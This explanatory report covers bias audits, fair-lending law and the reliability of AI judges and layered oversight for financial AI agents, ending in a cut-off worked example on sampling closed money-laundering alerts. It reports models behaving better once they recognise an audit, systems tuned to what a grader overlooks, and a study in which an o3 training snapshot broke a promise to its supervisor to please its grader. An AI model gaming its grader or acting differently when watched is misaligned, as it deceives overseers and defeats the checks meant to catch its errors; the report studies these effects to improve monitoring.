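In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), who work at the Bank of England but do not speak for it, made 1,500 such pairs of mortgage applications, with names associated with Black or White Americans. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3, showed no racial gap in approvals or in its confidence. The applications remained distinguishable by race inside the model, however, and when the researchers strengthened that difference, they could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. This suggests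 that a model that passes this test could become biased after a change. It doesn't show that Gemma 3 discriminates in ordinary use, because the researchers added as much as 40 times the average difference between the groups, far more than a name would normally produce. They also produced bias by adjusting the prompt, without explicitly asking for biased decisions, and by retraining a very small part of the model.

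A larger test also found little effect from names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable demographic difference, although the method did detect biases they planted. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to real applications.

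The amount of information in the prompt can matter too. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested models on setting mortgage rates for applicants whose race the prompt mentioned, and found generally smaller racial gaps when the prompt included fuller loan details. With the shorter prompt, three models showed gaps at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points found in an earlier study by Popick, a difference of about $390 a year on a $300,000 loan.

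Bias can also enter before the lending decision. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, researchers added deposits to bank statements and changed only the sender's name. Seven models classified deposits from people with English names as foreign 15.7% of the time. For non-English names, the rate was 58.3 percentage points higher on average. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the gap, and the researchers' own agent cut the average gap to 33.1 points. If a lender asks more questions about foreign deposits, applicants with deposits from these senders would face extra checks, even if the final decision ignored names.

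A lender needs to test its model with changed names and also compare approval rates between groups. Changing names would not have exposed the alleged problem with Earnest's use of colleges' cohort default rates, because an applicant with a different name would still have attended the same college. Comparing approval rates could have exposed it. That comparison uses data from ordinary decisions, so a model can't skew the results by behaving better when tested.

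### Whether unequal results are illegal

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. From 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised both. A policy with a disparate impact could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. One way to look for a less harmful alternative is to rescore applications with a variable removed.

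The CFPB removed this test effective 21 July 2026. Its regulation now prohibits neutral criteria only where a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people on protected grounds. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, according to National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories*.

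The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but doesn't mention effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race when they set policy, and could discourage them from using AI models that might expand access to credit.

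Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also point out that the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to another part of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about effects. The CFPB replies that the text surrounding that part supports the Court's reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact. The few appeals courts that have considered the question either assumed that it does or said so with little analysis.

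Opponents' practical argument is stronger for AI than for human lenders, because intent is already hard to prove and a model can learn a harmful pattern that nobody chose. Massachusetts did not allege that Earnest used the cohort default rate to harm Black or Hispanic applicants, so using the same variable would probably be lawful at the federal level under the new regulation.

Disparate-impact claims remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The change matters most for unsecured credit, such as cards and personal loans. Massachusetts had accused Earnest of breaking the federal credit law and the state's ban on unfair practices, which the CFPB can't repeal. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing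 civil-rights protections, including in lending, as Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the federal change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second suit in October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

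A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people whom lenders refuse in the meantime. The Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that this could limit disparate-impact claims to conduct after the court's ruling, although it is unclear what a lender would have to do to show good faith.

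## Merchant-risk assessments: how well AI models judge other models' work

The café example assumed that an AI judge caught 85% of the mistakes testers planted, but judges in real use can do much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) covers a live AI agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. Its built-in judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people found by reading the conversations. The judge graded only how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies, so it could easily miss other kinds of fault.

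In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Visa had five AI models explain which kinds of merchant are risky and then grade one another's explanations. They compared the models' grades with those of payment experts, and compared the models' views of merchants with real payment data.

### Five models grade one another

Card networks give each merchant a category code, such as 5411 for grocery stores or 7273 for dating and escort services. Some of the more than 800 categories have far more fraud and disputed payments than others.

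The researchers used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, Perplexity Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. They asked each model to describe five levels of merchant risk, from very low to very high. Each description had to cover business stability, the amount of regulation, fraud, returns and chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer disputes them), and give three typical categories. The models had the public list of codes and names but no transaction data.

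Each model then graded all five sets of explanations, including its own, from 0 to 10 on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the explanation matches how such merchants behave.
- **Rationale quality:** whether it is clear, well structured and professional.
- **Consistency:** whether risk rises sensibly from one level to the next.
- **Completeness:** how many of the 25 required points (five topics at five levels) it covers.
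- **Practical applicability:** whether someone who makes risk decisions could use it.

A model's grades vary from run to run, so each judge graded each set ten times and the researchers averaged the results. They ran the exercise once with the writers' names visible and once with them replaced by "Expert 1" to "Expert 5".

To measure bias, they compared each judge with the others:

bias of a judge on a text = that judge's score − the average score from the other judges.

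If a model gives its own work 9.3 and the other four give it 8.5 on average, its bias is +0.8. Wang and colleagues leave the judge's own score out of the average so that the score isn't partly compared with itself. With five judges, including it would shrink every bias by a fifth, here to +0.64. Leaving it out therefore changes the size of the biases but not their direction or order.

For any one text, the five judges' biases add up to zero. The measure can show that one judge is more generous than the rest. But if all five are too generous by the same amount, every bias is zero, so the researchers needed people to detect this shared error.

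### What the experts and the payment data added

Twenty-six specialists from a large payment network graded the same five sets on the same criteria, without knowing which model had written which.

| Model | Bias on own work, names shown | Bias on own work, names hidden | Own score minus experts' score | Experts' score | Correlation with payment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 | 8.88 | 0.77 |
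| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 8.81 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 | 8.20 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 | 8.05 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 | 7.73 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude seemed harsh on their own work because the other judges were too lenient. Their own scores for it were the closest to the experts'. Perplexity Sonar scored its own work 0.79 points above the experts' score but only 0.21 above the other judges' average, because the other four had also overrated it, by an average of 0.58. In 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and text, the score was above the experts', and the average excess was 0.46 points.

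The judges were much better at ranking. The other models' average scores put the five sets in the same order as the experts did. A firm choosing between two systems may need only the order, but one that sets a pass mark also needs accurate scores. With a pass mark of 8.5, the experts would have passed two sets and the other models three.

Hiding the names reduced the models' bias on their own work by about a quarter on average, but no model's bias changed direction. The remaining bias may arise because a model recognises its own style, or because it is strict or generous with everyone. The second explanation fits Claude, which marked GPT-5.1 down by about as much as itself. Gemini and Grok were also generous with several other models. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

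*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did find favouritism in a study of four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared how different judges treated answers from the same family, so that a family's better answers would not look like favouritism. Judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers in a pair also reversed the verdict 55.4% of the time.

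For the last check, Wang and colleagues used worldwide payment data from 2021 to 2024 to calculate a risk score for each of the 39 merchant categories the models had named. The score combined fraud, chargebacks, returns and similar indicators. They then calculated how closely each model's ranking of its categories matched the ranking by this score, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Four of the five models did clearly better than chance. All five correctly rated grocery stores very low risk, but some models put categories with little real risk in the highest class.

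This check provides limited evidence about AI judges because it tests how well the models ranked merchants, not how well they graded one another. When the models judged their own work, GPT-5.1 came closest to the experts, but it placed fourth on the payment data. Each correlation uses only 15 categories, so the differences between 0.56 and 0.77 could easily be due to chance. A direct test would have the judges grade individual risk ratings and then count how often the ratings they passed turned out to be wrong.

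### Two judges that agree on 91.6% of answers

A judge can also be tested on many short answers. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examines what financial language models lose when engineers compress them to make them cheaper to run. The study used the model DeepSeek to mark thousands of answers to numerical questions about company reports. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 3,000 of those answers again without access to DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two models agreed on 91.6% of them.

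Two judges will often agree by chance if most answers deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two judges had a kappa of 0.76, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. They achieved about three quarters of the agreement possible beyond that. Correcting for chance matters even more for money-laundering alerts, where nearly all closures are right. Two judges that each passed a random 95% of closures would agree on 90.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.

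Without seeing the judges' verdicts, one researcher then marked all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers the researcher accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the researcher rejected. Using Claude as the judge raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points, but the study's significant comparisons still held.

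Both judges were wrong on about 5.1% of answers, compared with 0.9% if their errors had been independent. The estimate comes from their individual error rates, 8.6% for DeepSeek and 10% for Claude, which add up to 18.6%. Exactly one judge was wrong on the 8.4% of answers where they disagreed. Subtracting that leaves 10.2%, which counts each shared error twice, so half of it is the share of answers both got wrong. Claude was also wrong on about 59% of the answers that DeepSeek got wrong.

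When two judges are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer. If staff reviewed only the disagreements, they would therefore correct 252 wrong verdicts but miss the roughly 150 that the judges shared. The estimate of shared errors is rough because it depends on about 14 answers in the sample and on one person's marking.

If a judge wrongly rejects a decision to close an alert, an analyst loses some time, but if it wrongly accepts one, a launderer may go undetected. A bank could therefore prefer the stricter judge, or close an alert only when both judges accept the decision.

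### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more AI judges helps less than one would expect from their number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human answer.

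For each judge, Kohli made a list with a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer. The correlation between two such lists is 1 if the judges err on exactly the same questions and 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about the other's. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r* across all pairs,

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 9 ÷ 4.52, or 1.99 votes. The 0.44 comes from another test in Kohli's study, in which the judges picked the better of two answers. On the sentence questions, the correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. Adding judges soon stops helping because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is less than 2.3 votes at a correlation of 0.44.

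The *r* in this formula has to be the correlation between errors, not the rate of agreement, because two judges that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of cases even if they never make the same error.

Effective votes measure how much independent information a panel provides, not its accuracy. Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, almost the same as its best member, at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 0.02%.

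Differences in question difficulty would make judges fail together even if they had nothing else in common, but they explained only about 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or about 14% when Kohli divided the questions into finer groups. Panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Kohli estimated this by drawing answers at random from the pool of annotators, which could overstate their independence. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

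Newer and better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

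Using judge models from different companies may not help much either. In Kohli's study, the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between models from different companies as among three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported higher correlations among models from the same developer, as well as among more accurate models.

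Adding weaker models to a panel can make its errors more independent. In the same study, the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8. But the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68%. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes. Replacing at most two strong members of small panels with weaker ones increased the panels' diversity by 25 to 56% and slightly improved their accuracy.

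A panel of AI models can outperform its best member even when the models' judgments overlap heavily. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labels for online shopping products, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

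To find out which case applies, a firm needs some answers labelled by people. It can also use these labels to correct a judge's bias, though *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) found that simple ways of combining judges usually work better when labels are few. The firm can also stop relying on agreement where judges tend to fail together. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates this risk for factual claims and sends risky approvals for a further check against source documents.

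### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Firms often place judges one after another instead of having them vote. Suppose that 4% of 10,000 decisions, or 400, are wrong, and that each of two judges catches 80% of wrong decisions. The first judge catches 320 and misses 80. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it catches 64 of those 80, leaving 16 wrong decisions undetected, or 0.16% of all decisions. If the judges tend to miss the same wrong decisions, and the second misses 60% of those 80, then 48 go undetected, or 0.48%.

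Testing the second judge on its own would not reveal this threefold difference. In the worse case, it misses 48 of the 80 errors that the first judge missed and 32 of the 320 that the first judge caught, so its overall catch rate is still 80%. To find the problem, testers have to give it the errors that the first judge missed.

If both judges miss the same share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then the second judge's miss rate on what the first one missed is

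m + r(1 − m).

When *m* is 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 gives the 60% in the example. The figures for DeepSeek and Claude also imply a correlation of about 0.5 when errors in both directions are counted. The table shows the formula's results for some of the correlations measured above.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Second judge misses, of what the first missed | Wrong decisions that get past both |
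|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent judges | 20% | 0.16% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open-weight one | 26% | 0.20% |
| 0.39 | Kohli's nine judges | 51% | 0.41% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 65% | 0.52% |
| 1 | Two judges with identical misses | 100% | 0.80% |

These estimates are rough because the correlations come from other tasks and include wrong rejections as well as misses. The 0.20% figure is probably too optimistic, since a small model is unlikely to catch 80% of the errors.

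At a correlation of 0.5, the two judges together do no better than a single judge that catches 88%. The second judge also creates extra work. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,600 correct decisions, staff have to re-examine 480 with one judge and 936 with two independent judges. Correlated judges would add less work because they would wrongly reject many of the same files.

### Checking a critique instead of the answer

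A further layer of review might still be worthwhile if it were easier to do. A supervisor may struggle to redo the café investigation but could quickly confirm a colleague's objection that the narrative leaves out one of the eleven payers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking a critique is easier than writing one, and whether this holds at each further layer.

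They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions, 64 per task. Some answered directly. Others read two answers, wrote a critique and chose their own answer. At the next layer, people read two critiques along with the original answers, and so on. The researchers then repeated the experiment with answers and critiques written by two AI models, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, on questions too hard for most of the participants. The table shows how often people chose the right answer.

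| Who wrote the earlier material | Subject | Answering directly | Critique | Critique of critiques | One layer further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| People | Maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 7B | English | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 72B | English | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Maths | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
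| Qwen 72B | Maths | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |

When people checked other people's work, accuracy rose at every layer, and the work took about the same time or less. Part of the gain came from the extra effort, since the final layer draws on six earlier pieces of work. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the final layer with majority votes that took similar effort. The final layer still beat the best of these votes by about 4 points in English and 3 in maths, though these margins are small because one question is worth 1.6 points.

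With AI-written material, most of the improvement came from the first critique. The last layer did worse than the one before it in three of the four tests, by one to three questions. Differences that small don't prove that the extra layer did harm, but they give little reason to add it.

When AI models did all the work, further layers helped little or not at all. When both answers given to a critic were wrong, Gemma2 9B recovered the right answer in 13.6% of cases at the first critique, 4.8% at the second layer and 2.7% at the third. Qwen2.5 14B did so in at most 1.6% of cases. These are small, old models, and today's would probably do better. But the result fits the evidence on correlated errors, because a critic that receives the same mistake twice has little basis for rejecting it.

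Later research supports using critiques, with limits. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a model that solved 40% of a set of competition maths problems helped a stronger model that solved about 72%. Poor critiques reduced the benefit, and with the worst ones the stronger model eventually did slightly worse than it did without critiques. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that adding layers of AI judges has limited value because the judges share biases and mostly check judgments for consistency rather than truth.

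Critiques can also make human reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers, who had worked separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. An AI system that checked the critiques found several faults in those written by people and none in the AI-written one.

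A firm might instead build a chain in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled this with four games and a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91% against the weaker opponent. With the best number of layers, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Success rates fell further for stronger systems.

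A first critique is usually worth having, and a second may be too. After that, a bank would probably gain more by having the reviewer recheck the account records than by adding another critique.

### Tuning a system to its grader

A judge can become less reliable once developers use its grades to improve the system it checks. Suppose a bank is choosing between two versions of its agent. Version A is wrong in 4% of cases, and the judge catches 80% of those errors, so it fails 3.2% of the files. Version B is wrong in 6% of cases but writes more persuasive narratives, so the judge catches only 40% of its errors and fails 2.4% of the files. Going by the grades, the bank would choose version B, and undetected errors would rise from 0.8% to 3.6% of files. This can happen without anyone intending it, because repeatedly picking the version with the best grades favours whatever the judge overlooks.

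Training can go further and teach a model to aim for high scores from the grader. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that aims for high scores looks the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether a model is following its grader's wishes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each in line with what it was taught the grader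 wants, the model is following the grader. The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognise a test. When they tried the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular party, it mostly identified the right party.

In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late snapshot from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

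| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A firm that tested it only in the first situation would have concluded that training had improved it. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks, the models also followed the grader more as training went on, though the increase was unclear in some tests.

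These snapshots were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the study didn't test financial agents. But its definition of a grader includes systems that monitor a model in use, as a bank's AI judge does. An agent with this tendency might account carefully for all eleven of the café's payers only if it believed that the judge counted them.

Payzun and colleagues recommend rotating judges and adding human spot checks to keep teams from tuning their systems to one judge. Rotation probably helps less than it seems, since a new judge is likely to share many of the old one's errors. The spot checks are more useful if the team that tunes the agent never sees the individual results, so it can't adjust the agent to pass them. If the judge's pass rate keeps rising while the error rate in the spot checks stays the same, the team is probably raising the agent's grades without improving its decisions.

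## A worked example: checking 100,000 closed alerts a month

A hypothetical bank has an AI agent that closes 100,000 money-laundering alerts a month without human approval. An AI judge reads every closure, passes 97,000 and flags 3,000. All numbers for this bank are illustrative. A closure counts as wrong if an experienced investigator, working from the bank's records, would have escalated the alert.

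The judge will have passed some wrong closures and flagged some right ones. These mistakes rarely cancel out, so the true share of correct closures is probably not the 97% that the bank could report to its board.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

The correction needs two accuracy figures for the judge: *q*₁, the share of right closures it passes, and *q*₀, the share of wrong closures it flags. If θ is the true share of right closures, the pass rate *p* consists of the right closures that the judge passes and the wrong ones that it misses:

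p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges.

Suppose the judge passes 99.5% of right closures and flags 60% of wrong ones. In the test by Torres and colleagues, a language model working alone also escalated 60% of suspicious alerts, though that was a different task. With these rates, θ is 0.57 ÷ 0.595, or 95.8%, so about 4,200 closures are wrong. The judge flags 3,000 closures, of which 2,520 are wrong and 480 are false alarms. It misses the other 1,680 wrong closures.

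The answer depends heavily on *q*₀. Each row below fits the same 3,000 flags:

| Share of wrong closures the judge flags (q₀) | Wrong closures | Wrong closures the judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,800 | 280 |
| 80% | 3,100 | 630 |
| 60% | 4,200 | 1,700 |
| 40% | 6,300 | 3,800 |
| 20% | 12,800 | 10,300 |

Small changes in *q*₁ matter too. If the judge passed 98% of right closures instead of 99.5%, two thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and only about 1,700 closures would be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns online content that breaks a platform's rules, also finds that false positives distort the count more when violations are rarer.

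The formula is useless if the judge flags nothing. With a pass rate of 100%, it gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever *q*₀ is. In *Catching One in Five*, the automated gate failed none of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, though people confirmed 23 defects in them.

### Why 200 labels are too few

To measure *q*₀, the bank needs people to label some closures as right or wrong. If they label 200 randomly chosen closures, they will find about eight wrong ones. If the judge flagged five of those eight, the estimate of *q*₀ is 62.5%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. Even if the bank knew *q*₁ exactly, the number of wrong closures could be between 2,700 and 10,400.

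The bank would learn about as much from these 200 labels if it ignored the judge. With 100,000 judged closures, the standard error of the corrected estimate (its typical sampling error) is approximately

√[(1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right closures among the labels. With 8 and 192, it is about 1.5 percentage points. Simply counting the errors in the 200 files gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they placed on this scale was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels used alone.

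By their rule, the best split of 200 labels is roughly 43 wrong closures and 157 right ones, which would cut the standard error to about 1 point. But people would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen files to find 43 wrong closures. The bank can't take them from the flagged pile, because the judge caught every wrong closure there and would score 100% on them.

### Reading what the judge passed

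A better plan is for people to review all 3,000 flagged closures and a random 500 of the 97,000 that the judge passed. The first group shows how many flags are false alarms, so the bank no longer has to estimate *q*₁. The second group shows what the judge misses.

In this example, the reviewers confirm that 2,520 of the flagged closures are wrong, and they find nine errors among the 500. That is a rate of 1.8%, which implies about 1,750 missed errors in all 97,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate (Clopper–Pearson) is 0.83% to 3.4%.

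| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures the judge missed | 800 | 1,750 | 3,300 |
| All wrong closures | 3,300 | 4,270 | 5,800 |
| Share of wrong closures the judge caught | 76% | 59% | 43% |

This range is wide, but much narrower than the one from 200 labels, and it doesn't require assuming how accurate the judge is. To halve the range's width, the bank would need to read about 2,000 passed files a month instead of 500.

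The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for American bank examiners, forbids examiners to change their error tolerance after they pick the sample. It also warns that a sample error rate below the tolerance isn't enough to pass. If the tolerance is 2% and a sample of 500 has nine errors (1.8%), the true error rate could still be above 3%.

The handbook gives a formula for how many files examiners must read, with no errors among them, to show that the error rate is below a tolerance *t* with confidence *C*:

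n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − t).

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the bank needs a sample of 299 files with no errors, however large the population. Even if all 500 files had been clean, the bank could have ruled out only error rates above 0.6%. There could still have been up to about 580 missed errors a month.

### Rare and serious errors

Most wrong closures will be minor, such as an alert that needed one more question to the customer. If one passed closure in a thousand, or about 100 a month, hides serious crime, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains none of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. The bank would need to read about 3,000 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

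A year of monthly samples would include about six such closures, but by then the agent would have made about 1,200 of them. The bank could combine the monthly samples only if the agent and its customers had stayed much the same.

Like below-the-line testing, a risk-weighted sample takes more files from the groups where the bank expects to find missed cases, here those where serious crime is more likely. Suppose 7,000 of the passed closures involve new business customers who send money abroad, and 70 of the 100 serious errors are among them. A random sample of 350 files from this group would have only about a 3% chance of missing all 70.

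The bank should check these 350 files in addition to the random 500. If it used 350 of the 500 checks for them instead, only 150 files would be left to represent the other 90,000 closures. Each of those files would stand for 600 closures, so one extra error would raise the estimate by 600.

The bank must still select files at random within each group. If an experienced investigator picks the files that look suspicious, the review may find more crime, but under the OCC handbook examiners can't estimate an error rate from such a sample. The bank also shouldn't use the judge's average accuracy to correct results from the high-risk group. According to the study of online content, the correction goes wrong when labelling errors are more common in high-risk cases, which seems likely here because complicated businesses are harder to assess.

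Risk weighting can also miss new laundering methods. The bank chooses the high-risk groups from what it already knows about laundering, and the agent's instructions probably reflect the same knowledge. If a new method used old domestic accounts with little activity, the alerts it triggered would fall among the other 90,000 closures, where reviewers could find them only through the random sample.

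### Planting known cases

Human reviewers also miss errors, especially rare ones. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when only 1% of bags contained one as when half did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners are also susceptible. A reviewer who has just read 60 sound closures in a row faces much the same problem.

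Airports address this with planted cases. Their software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback, and measures their performance.

The bank could mix 25 wrong closures, written by its testers, into the 500 passed files. If reviewers find 20 of them, they have caught 80%, so the 500 files probably contained about eleven real errors rather than the nine they found. The estimate of missed errors then rises from 1,750 to about 2,200. But with only 25 planted cases, the reviewers' true catch rate could be from 59% to 93%.

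Planted cases are better for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven ways of helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

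Most of the 3,000 flagged files are wrong, so the bank could use them to keep reviewers alert. It could put them in one queue with the 500 passed files and the planted cases, and hide the judge's verdicts. About 70% of the files in the queue would then be wrong, which might also lead reviewers to find errors that aren't there. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the sound files in the passed sample, they would add about five false errors to the nine.

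The main weakness of planted cases is that they can be unrealistic. Testers must be sure that a planted closure is wrong, so they tend to choose clear mistakes over the ambiguous ones that cause the most trouble. They can reduce this problem by copying real misses, such as alerts that the agent closed before the police asked about the customer. They should also keep adding new cases, because reviewers and developers will learn to recognise the old ones.

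### Letting the judge abstain

So far the judge has had to pass or flag every closure. It could instead abstain when its confidence is low and send the file to a person. The bank would then need to set the minimum confidence for a pass or flag.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set this threshold from labelled cases. They record the judge's uncertainty about each case, then look for the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. They compare that limit with the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval for the error rate, because the rate in the sample could be low by luck.

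Suppose the bank wants at most 1% of passed closures to be wrong, with 95% confidence. It has labelled 2,000 passed closures over four months, found 36 errors, and sorted the files by the judge's uncertainty. It then tests three thresholds, which it chose in advance, starting with the strictest.

| Which closures the judge may pass | Labelled files | Errors | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit for the true rate |
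|---|---|---|---|---|
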